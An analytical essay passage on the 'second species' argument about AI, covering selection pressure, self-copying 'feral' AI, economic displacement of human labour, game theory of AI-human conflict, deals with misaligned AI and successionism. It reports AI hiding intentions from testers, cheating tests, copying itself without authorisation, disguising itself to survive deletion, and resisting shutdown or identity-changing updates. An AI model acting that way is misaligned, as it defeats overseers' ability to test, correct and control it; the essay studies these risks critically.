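One of their objections is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control. He is right that ability doesn't create a desire to escape. But a chess program only gets better at chess. If developers select AI systems for running companies, the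 systems will get better at persuading people, handling money and planning ahead, all of which would help a misaligned system escape.

Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can modify an AI model once its developer has published it, and criminals may want very different traits from the ones the developer chose. Boudry answers that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that people with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, which makes it less likely that they will all turn out selfish. This is a good reply to the claim that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction, but a few very dangerous ones could still cause a disaster.

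Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge a complex system only by how it behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one task in a million. If testers give it 10,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance they will see no such failure. If customers then give it a billion tasks, it will fail about a thousand times.

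Testing is harder still if a system behaves well only because it knows someone is watching. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's software, which cut its cars' emissions during official tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and stopping it.

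That works against the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but selfishness could have another source. In Anthropic's experiment with programming tasks, a model that learned to cheat also began to hide its intentions, although nobody had trained it to. Selection would then only have to preserve the bad behaviour, and developers might accidentally help. If they remove nearly all the models that misbehave openly but few of those that hide it, the hidden kind will make up a growing share of the misbehaviour that remains.

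### When AI systems choose their successors

Comparing AI to dogs is reassuring because humans control the breeding, but it becomes less reassuring as AI systems take over designing new systems and deciding which to keep.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an early example. It selects a programming agent from a collection, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Versions that perform well can become the basis for others, and the process also improves the agents' ability to rewrite themselves. Müller and his colleagues think this is moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that humans chose the tests and so still decide what counts as success.

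He is right about this system, but people could lose much of their control while still officially having the final say. Suppose that AI systems propose 1,000 changes to a model every day and the staff have time to study ten. The other 990 are kept or rejected based on test scores. A change that makes the model better at programming will survive, but so will one that makes it better at cheating on the tests. If AI systems also write the tests, the staff may approve a model without having chosen any of its important traits.

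Boudry and Friederich argue that even AI that improved itself wouldn't be subject to blind selection, because it would plan its own development. That is probably true, but it isn't very reassuring. Like breeders, AI systems could select for the traits they want, and if their aims conflict with ours, they could deliberately pass those aims on much faster than natural selection would.

If the AI breeders had the aims their developers intended, they could make domestication work better. They could study all 1,000 changes and reject the dangerous ones, but they would have to be very reliable. If each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting flaw that nobody notices, the chance of getting through 48 generations without one is 0.99^48, or about 62%.

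So the domestication reply is strong while people really do the choosing, but it doesn't show that we will be safe once AI systems take over that role. By then the main danger would be misaligned AI, which was already part of Ngo's argument, and natural selection would add little to it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could cause a catastrophe in ways unrelated to natural selection. Competition would still matter, because it gives companies a reason to let AI do the choosing before they know whether they can trust it.

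### If AI systems go feral

Hendrycks and his critics agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", by analogy with farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Something like this has happened on a small scale in Tierra, a simulation in which simple programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites that lived on other parasites, though none of the programs could leave the simulation.

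Today's AI systems have more ways to escape. Müller and his colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They don't claim that these systems had evolved to do this. Evolution requires both copying and differences that the copies pass on.

Feral AI might be very hard to eradicate. Attempts to delete it could favor the copies that are best at surviving, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of disguised ones. If 1% of the copies were disguised beforehand, about 9% of the survivors will be. In the earlier example, a trait with a 10% advantage took 24 generations to spread that far.

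Boudry expects this to become an arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt down the feral ones. Hendrycks suggests a coalition of AI systems and humans to restrain dangerous AI. But he warns that the coalition would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if its AI members turned against humans.

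In a footnote, Boudry admits that humans are an exception to his rule, because our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be different, since it would have to compete with domesticated AI rather than with large, unintelligent animals. But the second species argument depends on this same example of humans. His optimism is therefore reasonable only if the AI systems on our side are about as capable as the feral ones and we can trust them.

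Boudry supports Müller and his colleagues' proposal to ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators would also need a measurable way to tell when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to require such controls. The ban should be easier to agree on than a general slowdown, because most companies can sell useful AI without letting it copy itself freely. They would give up little by obeying the ban, so even a modest penalty might deter them from breaking it. Criminals who wanted to release such agents would be much harder to deter.

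## Competition for resources: numbers, trade and conflict

Companies can run as many copies of an AI model as their chips allow, so AI systems can become numerous without escaping or evolving. The chips need electricity, land and raw materials that people also use.

### How many copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower humanity through sheer numbers, even if it were no more intelligent than people. He set aside the question of motive by asking readers to imagine that AI systems had, "for some weird reason", started working together to overthrow humanity.

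His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He took two figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them for a human-level system that arrives around 2036:

- Training the system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.

Dividing the computation used in training by the computation needed to run one copy for a second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. So a developer that reused its training computers could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips.

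These are 2022 guesses about a system that nobody had built, but the supply of chips has grown faster than the estimate required. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies, so all the world's AI chips could run at most 200 million. OpenAI has roughly a tenth of this computing power, enough for 20 million copies. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) also estimates tens of millions, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time. If a system that could do every task needed ten times as much computing power, the same chips could run only a tenth as many copies.

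AI can also work faster than people, so the number of copies can understate how much work they do. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computers. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people working around the clock, or about 220 million full-time employees, who each work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

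Karnofsky argued that people might not be able to stop AI systems by switching off their computers, because the systems could pay, trick or threaten people into renting servers for them, or make a company's servers look as if they were doing the company's work. He compared the danger to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down our civilisation and could reach us only through the internet.

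His estimate makes it plausible that AI could do as much intellectual work as a large country. But the danger depends on the copies coordinating, which he asked readers to assume. Without a common purpose, 200 million copies answering customers' emails would not act as an army, any more than 200 million office workers do.

### Dominance and resources

Altman wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that if humans and AI both want to be the dominant species, "they are going to have conflict", because only one can be. His solution was for humans and machines to merge, perhaps through electrodes in the brain or just through very close friendships with chatbots. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would start up digital intelligence and then fade away.

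Two species can't both be dominant, so Altman's conclusion follows if both insist on dominance. Most of what an AI system might want is easier to share. People and machines can divide electricity and generate more of it, and each may have something the other would trade for.

### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes a full hour. The accountant is worse at taxes but has a comparative advantage in them, because the accountant's time is worth less in other work. An AI that was better than us at everything might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it valued more.

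But the lawyer would never pay the accountant more than $500, because doing the taxes herself would cost her only that much. If a program could do them for $1, the accountant could charge at most $1. The accountant would still have a comparative advantage, but she couldn't earn enough from it to live on.

The cost of the computing power that could replace a worker therefore limits the worker's pay. If a chip works as fast as you do and rents for $2 an hour, you can earn at most $2 an hour. If AI makes chips so profitable to use that the rent rises to $200 an hour, you could earn up to $200. But if better software lets the chip do an hour of your work in 36 seconds, the limit falls back to $2.

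Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds the same limit in a model of economic growth. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce human work, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero. Their pay needn't fall with it. If total wages stay at 50 while the economy grows from 100 to 10,000, workers' share drops from 50% to 0.5%, but they can buy as much as before. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because it isn't important enough to be worth the computing power, which is more reassuring about whether people will have jobs than about what those jobs will pay.

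Two centuries of automation have raised average wages, which seems to support the optimists. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, replies that earlier machines did only some tasks and left others for people, while AGI could also do any new jobs that appeared. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* suggests that both views may be right at different times. In its model, wages first rise, because computers make the remaining human jobs more productive, and later fall as fast as computer prices do.

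Horses went through something similar. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) describes people and horses as living in symbiosis for centuries until the tractor made horses useless on farms. If a horse ate $3 of feed a day and a tractor did the same work for $1, a farmer would pay at most $1 a day for the horse's work, too little to feed it, even if the horse still had a comparative advantage in ploughing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, and that nothing in economics guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

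Salib and Goldstein admit that trade could fail in the same way if AI were short of energy. In an invented example, a person needs 30 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and everything else, and a robot can do the person's job with 5. An AI trying to get as much energy as possible would offer the person at most 5, which is too little to live on. If it were short of chips instead, it could be willing to give 30, because people don't need AI chips to survive. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and be left with a shortage of chips.

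People also own property, which horses did not. Someone with land or shares can live well without a wage, and voters can tax the owners of AI to support everyone else.

### Korinek's model

The economist Anton Korinek has modelled what happens when humans and machines draw on the same resources. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats both as entities that use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply work in return. ("Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," as he told the Darden School of Business.) In the simplest version, output is

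Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is something in fixed supply, such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are how much work each human and each machine does, and α is the landowners' share of output.

If people own the land, it pays them to add machines until another one earns only its upkeep, s_m. A person does A_h/A_m times as much work as a machine, so the human wage is

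w = s_m × A_h/A_m

For example, take 400 people who share 400 units of land equally. Set α at 1/2, and let a person and a machine each need 1 unit of output to keep going. If the number of people stays the same, each person gets:

| Work done by a machine (human = 1) | Wage | Rent from land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 25 | 25.01 |

As machines improve, wages fall almost to zero, but landowners become rich. Wages are below 1 in every row of the table, so anyone without land would starve. If the machines owned the land, they could spend the rent on more machines, and wages would fall to about half the figures in the table.

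Korinek argues that an economy does not need human customers. Machines could make things for other machines. For example, a chip factory might build chips for the AI that designs the next factory.

He shows that if machines keep getting more productive, both human wages and the number of humans fall towards zero, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Humans keep all the scarce resources, so AI has no real property rights.
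2. AI has no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
3. AI needs something that only human labour can help to produce.

The second condition looks unlikely, because AI and people both need electricity. The third holds only if AI can't do without human workers, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that. That leaves the first, under which people survive as owners. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests guaranteeing everyone a basic income, reserving some property for humans, or steering technology toward helping people.

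Korinek thinks that rich people who used technology to become far more intelligent would effectively be a separate species. Altman's merge might then save only those who could afford it, and everyone else would face the same competition as in the model.

### Why both sides might attack first

Korinek's first condition might be hard to keep without violence. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that AI systems without property or other rights would have good reason to fight. They consider misaligned AI that might win but couldn't be sure of winning. Their argument requires only that AI systems pursue goals rationally, not that they can suffer.

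The law currently treats an AI system as its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer will want to switch the system off or retrain it. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would probably support the developer, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.

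In the model, each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own goals. Only the order of the payoffs matters, since Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans therefore do better by attacking either way, and so does the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two companies to release a model early.

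A treaty wouldn't help much, because the winner of a war could abolish the court meant to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI a right not to be switched off would be enough. Such a right would burden humans, and if they expected AI to grow stronger, they would be tempted to go back on it while they still could.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A court can easily enforce a deal in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every trade, after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

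Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that later trades are worth less than earlier ones. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but often no number would be enough. Suppose trading has a probability d of ending for good after each trade. The expected total is then 3/d, which is above 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the chance of trading ending within a year would have to be below about 20%. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within months would have little reason to wait.

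The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, however long the two sides have been trading. But trade would make both sides richer, so there would be more to seize. An AI could trade honestly for ten years, become much stronger and then attack. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, and would make its other rights depend on not using its wealth to become more dangerous. Those rules would help only while people could enforce them.

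Even if trade is worth more than war, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involve humans of roughly equal ability, and Germany and Britain were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

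Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting would be worth 40% of the resources to each side on average, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, fighting would be worth 72% to it, so humans could keep at most 28%. If its chance were 99% and the war would destroy only 1%, they could keep at most about 2%. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, 2% would still make everyone rich, but people would keep it only because the AI would lose more than it gained by fighting for it.

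Korinek's model suggests that people should not let AI own property, while Salib and Goldstein's suggests that such a ban could start a war. A compromise might let AI systems own money and computing time but reserve land and a minimum supply of energy for people. That would give AI something to lose without letting it buy everything people need to live.

### Deals with misaligned AI

MacAskill wants to offer AI systems deals before they are strong enough to be confident of taking over. He told Wiblin in February 2026 that rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there already have good lives and don't want to risk them. He would let AI systems earn money for useful work or for evidence that they or other systems were misaligned. A company might offer a model $1 million to prove that its training had gone wrong.

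How much an AI would demand depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy that MacAskill values at about $1 quadrillion. If every dollar is worth the same to it, it will turn down any offer below $500 trillion. But suppose that each tenfold increase in its wealth is worth the same to it, and that a failed takeover would leave it with $1,000. It would then accept anything above

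√($10^15 × $10^3) = $10^9

or $1 billion. This is why MacAskill wants developers to train AI systems to be averse to risk.

A system that isn't averse to risk might still make a deal if it were weak enough. If its chance of taking over were one in a billion billion, an attempt would be worth a tenth of a cent to it.

MacAskill thinks that models already pick up some aversion to risk from human writing. He also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that under expected utility theory, even slight caution about small bets should become extreme caution about enormous ones. Someone who would always refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 should also refuse one where they could lose $1,000, however much they could win. But many people refuse the first bet and would take the second for a large enough prize. Rabin argued that the theory therefore describes people badly.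 An AI that learned from people might be just as inconsistent, so developers would need to test its attitude to large gambles directly.

The AI would also have to believe the offer, but it can't sue a company that breaks its word. Developers often test models in invented situations, so it might also suspect a trap. MacAskill suggests setting up non-profit organisations to keep the promises, like those that people rely on to keep their bodies frozen for decades. He also suggests that companies choose a special phrase and promise never to use it deceptively. A single lie would make the phrase useless, and a company might be tempted to lie if it thought this would expose a dangerous model.

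These deals seem worth trying because they would take few resources compared with the harm they might prevent. They would be most useful for detecting misalignment early. A superintelligence that was certain to win would have no reason to accept one.

### Losing influence without a fight

Humans could lose control even if no AI attacked them or wanted to. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger, argued that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, a government that ignored its citizens would have less to fear from a strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny.

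The losses could reinforce each other, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its owner asks. If AI companies came to provide most of a country's tax revenue, the government would have a reason to give them the land and electricity they want, even if food and housing became more expensive. The companies could spend some of their profits on persuading voters that this is progress, and people with less money would find it harder to campaign against it.

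Some oil-rich countries have had a similar problem. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its people's work and taxes, and many such governments give their people little say. But they still rely on human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and a government with AI soldiers and officials wouldn't have to worry about refusals.

Critics object that people would notice they were losing power. If AI systems did what their owners asked, anyone could ask one whether a policy would weaken people's position and how to stop it. Shareholders would still own the companies, and voters could still elect candidates who promised to tax them.

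This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity could gradually lose power without realising it. It is weaker against the argument from competition, since competition could push companies and armies to replace people with AI even if everyone understood where this was leading. Good advice would also be of limited use to people who owned nothing and whose votes no longer counted.

Norway is a hopeful example. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has put much of the oil money into a public fund that now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Countries could set up similar funds to hold shares in AI companies, and this would be easier while governments still depend on people's work and taxes.

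## Whether humans should prefer their own species

The second species argument assumes that it would be bad for AI to displace us. Most people don't need a reason to believe this, but effective altruists do. Many of them learned from Peter Singer to distrust the most obvious reason, which is that we are human and the machines aren't.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued against speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. He compared it to racism. He thought a pig's pain matters as much as equally bad pain in a human, though he didn't think we should treat pigs exactly like people, since a pig has no use for a vote. Singer accepts that an AI system that could feel pain would have the same claim on us. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes him as saying that we would have to give such a system moral status "at least like that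 of animals", and perhaps closer to that of most humans, depending on its abilities.

### People who welcome succession

Some people in the AI industry go much further and endorse successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human," according to a Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The disagreement apparently ended their friendship. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense". Both of Page's remarks come from other people's accounts.

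Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, told Jacobin that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He has also said that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. When asked about AI causing human extinction, he said it would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back".

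Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Death is inevitable too, and we still try to delay it. Evolution also doesn't always produce what we would call an improvement. Tapeworms, for example, lost the guts their ancestors had because parasites can live without them. So superintelligent AI could be "just the next step in evolution", as Page reportedly called it, without being an improvement.

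### An argument for replacement

Effective altruists have more reason to worry about an argument based on wellbeing, because it starts from things that many of them believe:

1. Some future AI systems will have wellbeing, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them.
2. Equal wellbeing counts equally, whatever a being is made of.
3. AI systems could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.
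4. We ought to do whatever produces the most wellbeing in total.
5. The AI systems that replaced us would in fact have good lives.
6. We can't have all those good lives and keep humanity as well.

If all six are true, we ought to let AI replace us. Singer's case against speciesism supports only the second.

**Whether AI can have wellbeing.** MacAskill told Mounk that the brain's computation matters, not its biology. If an alien had a different kind of brain but behaved just as we do, we would take its moral status seriously. He thinks today's AI systems are probably not conscious. He also said that researchers listed what the main theories of consciousness require, and someone then built a system that met the requirements, apparently without much difficulty. Hardly anyone concluded that the system was conscious. Perhaps the theories leave something out, or perhaps people will keep making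 the requirements stricter because they want to go on using AI as they like. Until someone can tell which, we can't rule out that the machines in a machine civilisation would feel nothing.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. This is hard to reject, because if surgeons could replace your neurons with chips one at a time without changing your experience, it would be strange to say that your pain had stopped mattering. But we can apply the principle only once we know that the experience is the same.

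**Whether AI could get more from the same resources.** Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources." They imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also enjoy life more. Evolution may have made our worst pains far stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from any single meal. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

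Their case is weaker for minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy. They imagine a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. It already has everything it wants, but a future with a trillion such minds doesn't sound wonderful, because nothing seems to be at stake for them.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet one of their main reasons to expect super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could become very numerous. A billion digital minds might well matter more than one person, but so would a billion people. India has more than 3,000 times as many people as Iceland, and people don't conclude from this that Iceland should give India its resources.

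The argument depends mostly on the premise that we must maximise total wellbeing. This premise is much stronger than anything in MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, which leaves room for rights. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist we ought to give them everything "and let humanity perish" if we are no longer useful. They immediately add that many ethical views deny this.

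In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tests the premise by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Page would want humans to win. He argues that a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people obviously wouldn't have been a racist, because people have a right not to be killed, even when someone happier wants their land.

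Rights don't remove the difficulty, though. Suppose that a country of 10 million people spends $200 billion on a basic income of $20,000 each. If 990 million digital minds then qualify for equal shares of the same total, each payment falls to $200, which might be enough for a digital mind to live well but would leave a person to starve. Equal votes would cause similar trouble. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) found the same pattern in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI, which all endorse general principles that could give human interests very low priority but recommend fairly conservative policies.

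Shulman and Bostrom's best answer is to restrict the copying of digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. A country could apply the same kind of limit to digital minds without treating their interests as less important.

**Whether the successors would have good lives.** An AI that took over because its training had gone wrong might care only about proving theorems. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum discussion, one commenter argues that such an AI wouldn't maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wants a future full of happy machines has to solve alignment first. Another replies that a misaligned AI could still aim at its own wellbeing and achieve it. It could, but it would have no reason to care about the wellbeing of the trillions of other minds it might create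 to work for it.

A utilitarian also has a strong reason to wait, because humanity could still hand over to AI later but could not recover from extinction. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. If a thousand years of research under human control made an empty or miserable future even one percentage point less likely, the benefit would outweigh the delay by a factor of ten thousand.

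Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would think the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find the third policy at least 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. Both sides should prefer this split to an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

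The human share could be large even though 0.01% sounds insulting, because the amount depends on what is being divided. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies has 10^13 stars, and 0.01% of those is a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive. But 0.01% of Earth's land is an area only slightly larger than Connecticut. The compromise is therefore generous only if AI systems get most of their resources from space, or if the human share includes the Earth.

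### The charge of suicidal compassion

Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI, thinks that some people building AI believe too much of this argument. In his September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, he claims that many people in AI development lean towards total utilitarianism and that some might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AI, though he doesn't claim that they want humans to die out. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in charge of everything, and utilitarians release AI systems that can take control because they think human control would throw away an enormous amount of future happiness. He calls their influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government might block it once AI can do most AI research.

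Some of Hendrycks's evidence is weaker than it looks. He correctly says that Shulman and Bostrom offer the 99.99% split as a compromise, but he says it leaves humans in "a terrarium" and omits their suggestion that people might find it nearly as good as owning everything. He also accuses them of renaming Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets more from any resource than everyone else would, to make it more palatable. They did change the name. An earlier draft used "utility monsters" in its abstract, and the later version calls the term pejorative.

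According to Hendrycks, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter than humans, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks treats the second group as utilitarians and uses the figures to argue that utilitarian thinking is more common among AI's leaders. But someone can think AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian, and an estimate for professionals in general, which is also one man's impression, is weak evidence about leaders. In 2024, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch put the share of AI developers who seemed willing to cause human extinction for some other goal at more than 1% and perhaps as high as 10%. The motives he listed included selfishness, anger at humanity and idealism about AI.

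The essay also cites Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, for the view that we should hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Adelstein did argue for handing over most high-stakes decisions in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), but Hendrycks leaves out the condition in its subtitle, "Once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested." Hendrycks is more careful with Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

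Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* objected that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing extinction. A utilitarian might also want humans to stay in control because AI systems may feel nothing, or may suffer. The movement's spending supports the commenters' objection, but doesn't completely answer Hendrycks. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the end of *Homo sapiens* isn't necessarily a catastrophe if something equally valuable follows. People who work to reduce existential risk can therefore still disagree about whether humans in particular must survive.

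One commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. We can reasonably doubt a principle that implies we should go extinct, but we should be suspicious of moral intuitions that favour us. The comparison with slavery is a good reason not to mistreat AI systems that can feel, but not a reason to let them replace us, since ending slavery didn't require the former owners to die.

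A single utilitarian with access to a powerful model might be enough to bring about Hendrycks's scenario. That is a good reason to make sure that no employee can release such a model alone, whatever that employee believes. It isn't much of a reason for the government to screen people's moral philosophy, because screening wouldn't stop someone acting out of greed or anger.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative is a theory he calls eigenism, from the German *eigen*, meaning "own". Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent u should judge an outcome by

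S_u = Σ c_u(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of each being i, and c_u(i) is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of u's identity i carries. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1. Hendrycks wants weights in between, so that parents can care more about their own children than about strangers.

To measure the weights, he treats an identity as a set of tiles, such as memories, skills and relationships. In the simplest version, everyone who carries a tile gets an equal share of the credit for it. If a trillion AI systems all carry the same 1% of your identity, mostly common knowledge such as the English language, they share that 1%, so a trillion happy AI systems count for no more than one. This blocks the argument that AI should replace us because there could be so many AI systems.

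Eigenism doesn't rule out preferring AI systems on the grounds that they could be much happier than humans. Suppose each human has a wellbeing of 1 and carries your whole identity, while each AI system carries 0.01 of it. A world of humans then scores 1, and a world containing only AI systems scores 0.01 times their average wellbeing, which is higher if they are more than 100 times as happy as humans. Hendrycks says that eigenism doesn't recommend replacing humans, but it would with numbers like these.

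The same rule gives strange results for human strangers. If all they share with you is common knowledge, a billion of them together count for no more than a thousand. A commenter in the forum discussion reported that a table in the paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The commenter also worried that the theory would justify sexism and racism, but noted that Hendrycks claims it doesn't support racism. Adelstein titled his response *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*.

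Closeness does not always favour humans either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we may have closer social ties to AI assistants and colleagues than to people on the other side of the globe. A theory that ranks beings by their ties to us could then rank those AIs above distant humans.

Hendrycks hopes that AI systems that share long histories with people would see human flourishing as part of their own interest. But an AI that had worked closely with 10,000 people might care about them and hardly at all about the other 8 billion. Hendrycks also expects an eigenist AI to accept the deletion of spare copies but strongly resist updates that change its core identity. Developers would need to make such updates if they discovered that a model had bad aims.

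### Descendants or strangers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, criticises the species comparison from the opposite side. He thinks it encourages people to fear AI as an outsider, when AI systems would be our descendants. We make them, train them on our writing and give them roles in our society. Our biological descendants would also drift from our values and eventually surpass us. We have drifted from the values of our medieval ancestors, and few people regard that as a catastrophe. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a similar, earlier phrase from the roboticist Hans Moravec, "the children of our minds".

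Hanson is right that a change in values isn't automatically a disaster. His comparison of AI to our descendants works best if AI takes over slowly and peacefully, with each generation helping to raise the next, and works badly if AI seizes power within our lifetimes. Parents may accept that their children will live differently and still object to being killed by them.

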